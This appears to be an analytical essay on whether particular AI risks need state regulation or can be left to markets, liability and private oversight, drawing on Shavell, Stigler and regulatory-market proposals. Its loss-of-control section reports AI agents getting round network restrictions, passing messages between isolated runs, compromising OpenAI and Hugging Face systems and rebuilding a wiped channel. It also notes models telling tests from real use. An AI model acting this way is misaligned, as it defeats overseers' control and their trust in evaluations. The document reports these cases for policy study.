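# Which AI Risks Call for State Action Rather Than Private or Market Governance

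## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and commercial pressures that limit the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. It involves governments, the companies that build AI systems, the businesses that use them, standards bodies, auditors, insurers, courts and customers. Some of the harms are ordinary, such as a shop's chatbot giving a wrong answer or recruitment software rejecting people unfairly. Others come only with frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time, some of which can break into computer networks with little human help. No government could deal with every one of these harms itself, and hardly anyone proposes that it should. The debate is about which risks need public authority, and for which parts of managing those risks. Economists and lawyers debated the same question about trucks and power stations long before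 AI.

### State, private and market governance

State action is any use of public authority or public capacity to deal with a risk. A ban is state action, and so is a government laboratory testing a model and publishing the results. Private governance consists of the rules and checks that companies, industry bodies, standards bodies or private auditors set and run. Market governance is pressure on a company through prices and contracts, such as when an insurer charges a careless firm more, a hospital refuses to buy software without a security certificate, or customers leave.

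Market incentives, private governance and state action overlap in practice. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of car insurers. After demand for cars surged following the Second World War, insurers funded crashworthiness ratings, a form of private governance, and lobbied for airbag mandates, a form of state action. Their motive was commercial, since safer cars meant cheaper policies and more customers.

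Lawsuits are hard to classify as either market or state governance. People who want to leave a risk to the market usually mean the market plus the courts, but Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that liability rules are themselves "an exercise of public authority". It makes sense to count lawsuits as a light form of state action, because the firm chooses its own precautions beforehand and a court decides afterwards who pays.

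*The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) working paper by King, Cohen and colleagues, sets out the possible arrangements as a range. It starts with command-and-control, in which the state prescribes what a firm must do. Next come performance-based regulation, in which the state sets the result and the firm chooses the method, and then market-based instruments such as taxes and tradable permits. These are followed by co-regulation, in which, according to the OECD's *Regulatory Alternatives* (2002), an industry typically drafts a code in consultation with government, and industry bodies rather than officials usually punish breaches. The range ends with self-regulation, though even there the state is seldom absent. The OECD says firms sign up to voluntary codes because a good reputation brings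 in sales and because a code may prevent a harsher law. The second reason depends on a government that could pass such a law.

King and colleagues find that governments increasingly blend public and private regulation in the digital economy. Public bodies set the objectives and leave the means, and much of the day-to-day regulating, to private actors under public oversight. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose a blend of this type for AI, in which companies would have to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Finance already has something close to this in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hadfield and Freedman cite this case, along with railways and the internet's naming system, as evidence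 that private bodies coordinate technical matters well but need state backing for anything more. They may be right, but their cases are few and hand-picked, and their essay, published by Freedman's own organisation, Fathom, is also an argument for licensed private oversight of AI.

### Five tasks

Handling a risk involves several jobs that different bodies can do: setting the acceptable level of risk, writing technical standards that keep a product within that level, testing whether the product meets them, enforcing the standards, and paying for any harm that still occurs.

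*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents. The probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers, by contrast, mostly apply their own limits in the form of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer will add safeguards or hold a model back. These thresholds are used as a proxy for risk, but they don't specify how likely harm is or how bad it would be, and Ziosi and colleagues find that companies apply them unevenly.

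Whether companies should do this job at all is partly a question of values, because engineering skill cannot settle whose tolerance for risk should count. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry cannot do it alone, because appetites for risk differ so much between sectors, institutions and countries. For example, damage to infrastructure that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poor one.

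Writing standards is more technical, and private bodies often do it. In the United States, the National Fire Protection Association writes fire codes, and state fire marshals then adopt them into law. The OECD observes that compliance is harder to check when each firm can choose its own method, so some of the burden shifts from those who write the rules to those who test. Many governments respond with "safe harbours", methods that officials will accept as compliant. If every firm adopts the safe harbour, the state has in effect prescribed the method.

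Governments' most visible activity in frontier AI has been testing. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Countries founded these bodies "to develop the science and practices to design, evaluate, and use AI responsibly", according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The British and American institutes both do pre-deployment testing, examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before it is released or used.

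*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) nonetheless argues that private auditors should do most of this work while governments set and enforce the rules, much as in financial auditing. It argues that AI systems change fast, that auditing them requires deep specialisation and access to confidential material, and that spreading the work avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. In financial auditing, however, companies choose and pay their auditors. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) counts an outside checker as independent only if the organisation it examines neither pays it nor has authority over it, a test most commercial auditors would fail.

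Enforcement covers the power to fine, withdraw a licence, block a release or shut a system down. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. They write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. A safety institute that only tests and advises is in the same position unless another public body acts on its findings.

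The company at fault, its insurer or taxpayers can pay for harm. Unless someone arranges this, the victim bears the loss. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what, so here too one task depends on another.

### Terms from economics

An externality is a cost, such as the damage from factory smoke, that an activity puts on people who are not party to it and that its producer does not pay. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, considers it the main market failure in AI, since developers and their customers take most of the benefit of more capable systems while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. One remedy is to make developers pay for the damage. Weil, a legal scholar, wants this remedy at the centre of AI policy but identifies gaps in it. One is misinformation that sways an election, which is unlikely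 to lead to a successful claim against anyone. Another is the harm that follows when information released by one laboratory helps rivals catch up and the whole field speeds up, because a court could not sensibly hold that laboratory liable for it.

Safety research poses a separate problem because it is what economists call a public good. Once a laboratory publishes a better way to make models reliable, every competitor can use it without leaving less for the others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because the producer cannot charge everyone who benefits. The threat of a lawsuit does not fix this shortfall, so Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and philanthropy.

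Information asymmetry means that one party knows much more than the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard result to AI: if buyers cannot tell well-governed models from badly governed ones, good governance earns no premium and badly governed models crowd the market. This is a reason for some outside check. But regulators also know less than the companies, because much of the relevant knowledge is proprietary. This makes it hard for them to turn a demand for "safe AI" into requirements an engineer can follow.

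A judgment-proof firm has assets smaller than the damage it could cause, so the threat of being sued deters it too little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who will treat liability of $100,000 exactly like liability of $30,000, having nothing more to lose. Similarly, an electricity company worth $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. AI developers can be worth far more than that, but the reasoning applies to any firm whose worst accident would cost more than the firm is worth.

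Two years earlier, the same economist had proposed a general test for choosing between lawsuits and safety regulation. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares them on four counts: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. The case for liability is stronger when private parties know more about the risk, and the case for regulation is stronger when the harm is too large for the injurer to pay for or is unlikely to reach a court.

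The four do not include regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve the firms they should restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its theoretical basis in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, credit the article with changing how economists analyse regulation but think its boldest claim went too far. Within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats rules as barriers to entry. Stigler also found looser limits on truck weights in states with longer rail hauls and attributed this to the railways' influence, but those states may have had looser limits because heavy trucks endangered fewer people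 there. Both objections are reasons to demonstrate capture case by case rather than assume it.

AI has features that make regulatory capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, a wide gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. It adds that officials who recognise how little they know ask the companies they oversee for advice. Concentration would also be a problem for private overseers, because an auditor with only a few possible clients cannot easily afford to lose one.

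### Four example risks

Suppose an online shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a coat, when the shop's policy gives her 30. If the shop honours the promise, it loses the price of the coat; otherwise, the customer does. She discovers the error when the shop refuses her refund, and the shop can find it in its complaints and chat records. The shop can correct the bot or switch it off the same day. The company that built the underlying model is badly placed to help, as it has probably never seen the returns policy. The harm is small and falls on someone who was dealing with the shop directly. It may also be too small to be worth a lawsuit, which is a bigger problem if the bot has told a thousand other people the same thing.

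In the next case, an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks down older candidates. The applicants who lose out had no part in the contract between the employer and the vendor. Each sees only their own rejection, with no sign that age played a part. The pattern appears only across many decisions, so only the employer, the vendor or an outsider who can obtain the records can see it. Even then, the harm may be hard to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues list discrimination among the harms that are difficult to estimate clearly. Testing the model alone can miss it because, as the Knight essay argues, such harm arises from how an organisation uses a system as well as from the system itself. The employer can stop using the software, and the vendor can change it.

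A model that can find and exploit software flaws can cause harm much more widely. Any organisation that runs vulnerable software could be a victim, as could the patients or bank customers who depend on it, and most of them will never have dealt with the developer. The developer can detect this ability through testing, as can a safety institute or specialist firm with enough access, but the software's owners may not learn of the danger until an attack. Before release, the developer can withhold the model or restrict who uses it. Once it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can no longer do either, and software makers must repair the flaws while police pursue attackers. The same model can help with repairs, since owners can also use it to find flaws. Officials usually class this danger as a national security risk. In AI policy, that term commonly covers help with cyberattacks and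 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does not normally cover discrimination or consumer losses, however many people suffer them.

The last example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and cannot readily be stopped or corrected. A partial case occurred between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of an account by a scientific panel that the United Nations General Assembly set up. During internal training and cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got round network restrictions and exchanged messages across runs that should have stayed separate. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face was not involved in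 the evaluations, and a similar incident with more capable systems could harm anyone.

Very few people could have seen it. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. The OpenAI agents were running inside the company, so a check at public release would have come too late to catch them.

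OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled the machines they ran on, but its first attempt failed. It rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but once evaluations restarted, they built a new board within days. If a system had copied itself onto computers elsewhere, the developer could not shut it down. The owners of those computers, possibly in several countries, would have to find it and shut it down themselves.

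## Why firms protect against some risks and neglect others

The shop's chatbot, the hiring software, the hacking-capable model and the AI agents that slip out of control differ in who bears the losses when something goes wrong, and this largely determines how much a company will spend on prevention. Economists worked out the reasoning for ordinary accidents such as car crashes and pollution, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys it.

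### What a precaution is worth

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident would do. Extra care lowers the chance, though each further dollar lowers it by less than the last. Society as a whole bears both the spending and the expected harm, so the best x is the one that minimises

x + p(x)·H

A firm that had to pay in full for every accident it caused would minimise the same sum and choose the same x. But no court can collect more than the firm owns. If A stands for the assets a court can reach, the firm minimises

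x + p(x)·min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. As long as H is below A, the firm's sum and society's are identical. Once H exceeds A, the firm is judgment-proof, and any further harm costs it nothing.

Suppose a safeguard costs $400 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5% (the figures are invented). It saves society an expected $2.5 billion a year (0.5% of $500 billion), about six times its cost. But a firm with $60 billion in assets can lose at most $60 billion, so the safeguard saves the firm at most an expected $300 million a year. Because that is less than the $400 million cost, the firm declines. Its managers could know every figure and still be right, from the shareholders' point of view, to make that choice.

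A firm with more than $80 billion in assets would buy the safeguard if it were certain to pay for the disaster, but even a rich firm may escape liability. For a firm with $300 billion in assets and a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the safeguard is worth $375 million, which is less than it costs, so that firm declines too.

Suppose a $1 million fix cuts the chance of a $50 million loss to a firm's own customers from 10% to 5%. The fix saves $2.5 million on average, so the firm will buy it without any regulator if it bears the loss through refunds, damages or customers who leave. If the firm bore less than 40% of the loss, the fix would cost the firm more than it saved.

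### Customers and strangers

Whether a firm bears its customers' losses depends partly on what the customers know. Suppose 100,000 customers share the $50 million loss, so each would lose $500. The fix lowers each customer's expected loss from $50 to $25 and adds $10 to the price. It therefore cuts what Shavell calls the "full price", the market price plus the loss a buyer expects to suffer, by $15. Buyers who can see this will switch to a vendor that makes the fix, so vendors have a reason to make it even if nobody sues.

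Buyers seldom know how risky a particular vendor's product is. If they know only the average risk across similar products, a careful vendor can't charge extra for being careful, and without liability no vendor will spend anything on it. If buyers also underestimate the average risk, they will buy too much of the product. They may also turn down a warranty that would protect them, because it looks expensive for what it covers. Buyers of AI products are often in this position, which is a good reason to keep vendors liable even to their own customers.

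Strangers have less leverage than customers because they have no purchase to withhold. In principle, they could pay the firm to take care. If a factory's smoke does $1,000 of damage and a $100 filter would stop it, the neighbours could offer the factory more than $100 to install one. Shavell lists the usual obstacles to such bargains: victims are too numerous to organise, don't know in advance who will injure them, or don't know they are at risk. All three apply to patients whose hospital might be disabled by an AI-assisted attack.

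### Strict liability and negligence

The firm's calculations above assume strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Most accident law instead uses negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. Shavell notes that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

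This changes the decision about the $400 million safeguard. If courts would treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, a firm that installs it owes nothing after a disaster. A firm that leaves it out faces a 1% chance of losing $60 billion, an expected cost of $600 million. Even a judgment-proof firm would therefore install the safeguard if it had more than $40 billion and expected to lose in court without it.

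Negligence liability has two weaknesses. First, to decide what reasonable care is, a court has to know what precautions cost and how well they work, and hardly anyone knows this for frontier AI. Second, even with the safeguard in place, a 0.5% yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster remains. The careful firm never pays for that expected harm of $2.5 billion a year, so it has no financial reason to ask whether it should build the system at all. Shavell calls this the problem of the activity level. Negligence law governs how carefully people drive but not how many miles they drive. For AI, the activity level is how many powerful models a developer trains and how widely it runs them. Strict liability would make the developer account for the remaining expected harm, but only up to the limit of its assets.

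### Lawsuits or safety rules

Shavell's four tests for choosing between lawsuits and regulation follow from this reasoning. One test is who knows more about the risk. An official must know the cost and effect of each precaution to write a good safety rule. A court applying strict liability only needs to measure the harm and leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. But victims must know that something has happened before they can sue, and people breathing an odourless carcinogen may not know.

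The second test is whether a firm can pay for the harm it causes, and the third is how likely it is to escape a lawsuit. Injurers escape when nobody can trace the harm to them or when suing costs more than the claim is worth. Courts could make up for this by raising damages. If only one in ten injurers has to pay, charging that one ten times the harm restores the incentive to prevent harm. This would work against a shop whose chatbot has misled a thousand people, but not for a $500 billion disaster, because the firm responsible could not pay even the original damages.

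Tracing can fail completely when several products could have caused the harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause. If an attacker used one of four equally capable AI models and nobody can establish which, each developer is 25% likely to be responsible, so none pays. All four know this in advance, which weakens their incentive to prevent the harm. Courts have sometimes divided damages by market share instead. That restores some incentive, but a careful developer then pays as much as a careless one with the same market share.

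The last test is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money only after harm has occurred, while an inspectorate costs money every year, which favours lawsuits for rare harms. For harms that continually reach millions of people, proving each victim's damages is likely to cost more than a rule.

| Risk | Who knows most | Can the firm pay? | Will it escape suit? | Cheaper to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
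| Chatbot misstates the refund policy | The shop | Yes | Often, since claims are small | Refunds and small claims |
| Hiring software marks down older people | Employer and vendor | Usually | Often, since applicants see only their own rejection | One public inquiry into the records |
| Model that can hack | Developer on the model, governments perhaps on the attackers | Not for the worst attacks | Often, since attackers hide and several models may be capable | Depends on how common attacks become |
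| Loss of control | Developer, imperfectly | Not in the worst case | Less often, if the system is traceable to one developer | Lawsuits, until something happens |

For loss of control, lawsuits have two advantages: developers know more than officials, and courts cost nothing until someone sues. But no firm could pay for the harm, which favours regulation and should count for more here, because the money saved on inspectors is trivial by comparison. A shop whose chatbot lets customers down is likely to escape suit, but it also loses customers, which weakens the case for regulation. The hiring case favours a public body with the power to open records rather than a detailed rulebook for software.

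Shavell thought that societies already divide the work roughly this way, leaving typical accidents to the courts and regulating major hazards to health and the environment directly. In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and liability is too weak because some injurers escape it or cannot pay. Either one can outperform the other, but using both is generally best.

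Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue for setting safety standards in advance because courts make errors. Even a careful firm can't be sure of winning in court, and that risk discourages useful activity. A standard set in advance reduces the uncertainty, a benefit that doesn't depend on whether firms could otherwise escape liability. They argue that a firm that complies should face no liability in some situations and only reduced penalties in others. The idea suits AI, where nobody can yet say what a court would count as reasonable care. But if compliance fully protects a firm, it has no reason to take precautions the standard leaves out, and early standards for a new technology will leave out a lot.

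Safety rules are also only one answer to a firm that cannot pay. Shavell discusses several others:

- **A tax equal to the expected harm.** In the example, the firm would owe 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion a year, and half that with the safeguard. It could afford either bill, and would happily spend $400 million to save $2.5 billion. But the government would have to know the probabilities, and for loss of control there is no agreed figure.
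- **Compulsory insurance.** A $60 billion firm won't choose to buy $500 billion of cover, because most of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. Forcing it to buy improves care only if insurers can see its precautions and price them. If they can't, the insured firm has even less reason to be careful.
- **Liability for a richer party with some control,** such as a parent company. This might extend to a cloud provider, though courts and lawyers would then have more parties to deal with.
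- **Minimum assets.** This keeps out firms that could not pay, including some small ones whose products would do more good than harm.
- **Criminal penalties.** Managers who would gamble with the company's assets may not gamble with prison.

Each of these requires a legislature or a court, so the judgment-proof problem supports state action in general, but only sometimes supports rules on how developers build their models.

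### Harms that are spread out, late or hard to trace

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to a source. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which takes no position on policy.

Firms have less incentive to prevent a harm that is spread thinly, because no single victim has enough at stake to sue. A delayed harm counts for less today. A firm that expects a 10% annual return on its money would spend at most about $390 million now to avoid a $1 billion loss in ten years, and the executives who made the decision may have left by then. When a harm is hard to trace, a court can't connect it to anyone's choice. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for an AI system is already split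 among the model's developer, the company that builds an application on it, the organisation that deploys it and the user. In their example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the product's development costs.

A small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. A hospital choosing software will consider the risk to its own patients, but it has little reason to pay extra to reduce the chance that every hospital fails on the same day.

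A similar gap arises with public goods, because a firm that pays for safety work gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that a piece of safety research costs $100 million and would save each of five laboratories $40 million in expected losses. The research is worth $200 million to the five together, but no laboratory will pay for it alone. Full liability doesn't close the gap, because the $40 million already includes the damages each laboratory would owe. The laboratories could pool their money, or a government could pay. Incident reports have the same problem to a greater degree, since a company that publishes its failures helps its rivals and hurts its own reputation.

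Competition makes it more expensive for firms to be careful. A month of extra testing may take little staff time but lose a firm many customers to a faster rival. In a winner-takes-all race, which economists have modelled formally, the lost time could outweigh everything else. Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure on countries, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if they think other countries won't slow theirs.

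### The case against state action

None of this shows that a government would do better. The economist Harold Demsetz made this point in 1969 against Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in research because it is risky, so a government or another body not driven by profit should finance it. Demsetz replied that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal one, which he called the "nirvana" approach. The useful comparison is between a real market and a real government. In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) finds the same approach in proposals for regulating AI and follows Demsetz in dividing it into three fallacies.

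Zhang criticizes some supporters of licensing and auditing for assuming that if companies do a job badly, officials will do it better. According to Zhang, these supporters point to the profit motive but neglect the weaknesses of governments, which lack technical expertise, struggle to gather and process information, and react slowly. Zhang also argues that companies under enough market pressure keep improving their models and making them safer without being ordered to.

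The "free lunch" fallacy is ignoring the downsides of a remedy. Zhang's example is Article 4 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which forbids so many kinds of output that it amounts to a zero-risk standard. Companies can comply only by making their chatbots refuse many requests, so users don't get the answers.

The last is "the people could be different", which means judging AI against a world in which people behave perfectly. Some researchers want language models to have a legal duty to tell the truth, although people often speak carelessly. Others demand explanations of AI decisions that no human decision-maker could give. The fair comparison for hiring software is with human recruiters, who are also biased and whose real reasons nobody can inspect.

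The objection also applies to the $400 million safeguard, because the calculation assumed that somebody knew which safeguard worked. If a regulator couldn't tell, and required seven safeguards costing $400 million each, only one of which worked, the rules would cost $2.8 billion a year to prevent $2.5 billion of harm.

Lawmakers' limited knowledge of AI is a bigger problem because legislation is slow. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. One rule that may have become outdated is the compute threshold, which covers a model if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold as 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Developers have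 since learned to improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

Even a quick and knowledgeable regulator might serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. According to the theory of regulatory capture, this can happen because a firm has far more at stake in a rule than any one member of the public. In the example, a rule requiring the safeguard would cost the $60 billion firm $400 million and save it $300 million in expected liability, so the firm would gain by spending up to $100 million a year on lobbyists and lawyers to stop the rule. The public would gain $2.5 billion, but among 300 million people that is about $8 each, too little to make reading a consultation paper worthwhile, so officials will hear mostly from the firm.

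Capture can also produce too much regulation, which was Stigler's main concern. A large developer can afford a requirement that costs $400 million, but a start-up with $300 million can't, so the large developer may welcome the requirement or even propose it. A large developer's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is good.

Officials have incentives too. Everyone will blame an official who approves a model that does great harm, but few people will notice a useful model that was never released. Where this is true, regulators will tend to be too cautious for much the same reason that judgment-proof firms are too careless, which is that other people bear part of the loss from their decisions.

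ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) takes the argument down to individual risks. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank wary of rules that might slow innovation. It sorted 28 common worries about AI by the response each one needs:

| Recommended response | Number of concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| New regulation specific to AI | 4 | Fraud, safety failures, police surveillance, harmful automated decisions |
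| New regulation not specific to AI | 6 | Help with known bioweapons, data breaches, election deepfakes |
| AI-specific measures other than regulation | 8 | Discrimination, cyberattacks, novel biological threats, superintelligence |
| General measures other than regulation | 5 | Displaced workers, political bias in chatbots |
| No new policy | 5 | Mass unemployment, tech monopolies, unhealthy attachment to chatbots |

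Much of ITIF's reasoning is about incentives. It expects banks to correct faulty lending software because bad loans and lost customers cost them money. It is more worried about public-sector decisions, where market forces are weak and mistakes mostly harm the people the decisions affect. It argues that civil rights law already covers discrimination by AI and that the auditing industry is too immature for compulsory audits. It considers a chatbot's help with bioweapons minor because the information is available elsewhere, and would rather have laboratories that run experiments for remote clients check who those clients are. It calls the dangers of superintelligence hypothetical and unprovable, and proposes an institute to study how to recognise a superintelligent system.

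This case against state action is weaker than it looks. Most of the 13 measures in the two "other than regulation" groups involve public money or public bodies. For instance, two federal departments would develop tests for dangerous biological capabilities, and a federal centre would build AI tools for cyber defence. ITIF proposes new government action for all but five of the 28 concerns. It objects mainly to binding rules on developers, and none of its four AI-specific regulations would require a company to make a frontier model safer before releasing it.

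### How far the objection reaches

Zhang expects self-regulation to work especially well when users can see the improvement and it matches what the public expects. Fixing a chatbot that misquotes the returns policy meets these conditions, but improving a laboratory's ability to contain its own agents does not, because customers can't see that ability and the product works just as well without it. Zhang also says that the essay challenges only the thinking behind particular proposals, not their conclusions. Demsetz's demand for a comparison of real alternatives applies equally to anyone who would leave a $60 billion firm to manage a $500 billion risk.

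Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators know too little and design their proposal around that. They still think self-regulation is inadequate, because developers' incentives differ from the public interest, the damage could exceed what a developer can pay, and democratic governments ought to have a say over a technology that may transform society. They suggest starting with broad legal principles, such as a duty to develop frontier systems safely, and letting developers work out the methods while regulators and outside experts watch closely. Governments would urgently build up their own expertise, and the rules would become more specific as knowledge improved. The proposal assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at designing precautions themselves.

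The assumption is plausible, but it depends on good evidence from testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Broad principles also leave a lot to the judgement of officials who are in constant contact with the companies, which is when regulatory capture is most likely. Keeping liability alongside the rules would help somewhat, since victims could still sue when a regulator had been too friendly, and this is a reason to be wary of letting compliance with the rules remove liability altogether.

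A regulator's ignorance also matters less as the harm at stake grows. The $400 million safeguard would break even by cutting the chance of disaster by only 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.5, so a regulator could overestimate its effect sixfold without making society worse off. The $1 million fix leaves much less room for error. But nobody has a reliable estimate of either the size or the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a regulator free to imagine a large enough disaster could justify any rule.

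The objection to new AI rules is strongest in cases like the chatbot, where the shop knows the most, bears much of the loss and can fix the problem in a day. It also has some force for hiring software, because the comparison with human recruiters is fair and ITIF is right that discrimination is already illegal. But rejected applicants are not the vendor's customers and can't see the pattern, so customer pressure won't replace an agency that enforces the existing law.

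ITIF's argument is weakest on hacking and loss of control, where the victims are strangers, the worst harms exceed what a firm can pay, and users may never see the danger. Only its advice on method holds up there, which is to avoid zero-risk standards and detailed requirements that will be out of date before they take effect. The evidence behind ITIF's lighter treatment of these risks has also become less convincing. On bioweapons, it cited a 2024 finding that language models did not significantly raise the risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. On hacking, ITIF quoted a view that machine learning might never matter for some parts of an attack, which is much harder to rely on since the break-in at Hugging Face.

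## Licensed private overseers: the proposals and the models

A government could set a goal and require companies to hire independent specialists to work out how to reach it, if officials know too little to write good technical rules and companies have too little reason to protect strangers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed this for AI in December 2019 and called it a regulatory market. Later proposals borrow the idea but differ on whether companies must take part and what they get in return.

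### Regulatory markets

Governments leave much of the detail of AI regulation to industry standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark object that many of those details are value judgements, which engineers have no mandate to make. For example, in 2021 an international standards body published statistical measures of bias in AI systems, although elsewhere in the economy judges, juries and specialist regulators decide what counts as discrimination. In a regulatory market, government would make the value judgements and private firms would do the engineering.

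The government first sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified disadvantage to protected groups in hiring. A private regulator, which may be a business or a non-profit, gets a licence by showing that its methods achieve the outcome. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The regulator can write rules, inspect its clients and fine them, or build tools that monitor their systems automatically.

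The government then audits the regulator by examining its clients. In banking, for instance, officials could randomly sample transactions from one regulator's clients and count the cases of money laundering. If a regulator fails, the government can put conditions on its licence or revoke it. Private regulators are therefore supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on leniency.

Hadfield and Clark use the example of AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. These companies try to get dangerous help out of a model before criminals do. A public panel of experts would license a company if its tests gave "high confidence" that a model did not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. The panel would define "high confidence" and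 revise the definition as methods improved.

This example is harder than banking because nobody can wait for attacks to happen and then count them. The panel has to judge whether the tests are any good, which takes much of the expertise that governments were short of in the first place. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical staff, but they think the job would be easier because officials might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That is plausible for hiring software, but in frontier AI there may be hardly more developers than regulators.

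### Legal protection for companies that join

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a system of private oversight with voluntary membership. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that were technically credible and independent of industry. Some of the commission's seats would be reserved for officials such as the head of the federal standards agency, and Congress and the president would fill others. Each private body would publish safety standards, certify the developers that met them and audit those developers once a year.

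In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort, the law of civil wrongs, over harm done by people who misused its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Ball argues that a developer of general intelligence could otherwise face claims over almost anything people do. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims, who receive only about half the money awarded.

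One weakness of the telephone comparison is that a developer can test a model for hacking ability and hold it back, whereas a phone company cannot test a line for its potential use in fraud. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the comparison supports regulation as much as immunity.

The protection lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It doesn't cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes, so it would do little for a vendor of biased hiring software. It also doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI, whose agents were running in its own evaluations. But if a criminal used a certified model to attack a bank, the bank's customers could not sue the developer, and Ball's scheme has no fund to compensate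 them. One of Ball's softer versions would limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage.

A voluntary scheme also appeals least to companies with little to lose in a lawsuit. In the earlier example of a disaster with a 1% yearly chance, the developer with $60 billion in assets faced up to $600 million a year in expected liability, so it might pay a lot for protection. A start-up with $300 million in assets faces at most $3 million a year, so it has little reason to join, even if its model is just as dangerous. Ball's scheme relies on the fear of lawsuits, so, like liability itself, it is weakest for judgment-proof firms.

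Ball wants several private bodies rather than one because a single regulator tends to add requirements and costs over time. Some of these bodies could try new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers, and others could specialise. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its model often can't monitor how people use it, so it may need different standards from a developer that keeps its model on its own servers.

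### Independent verification organisations

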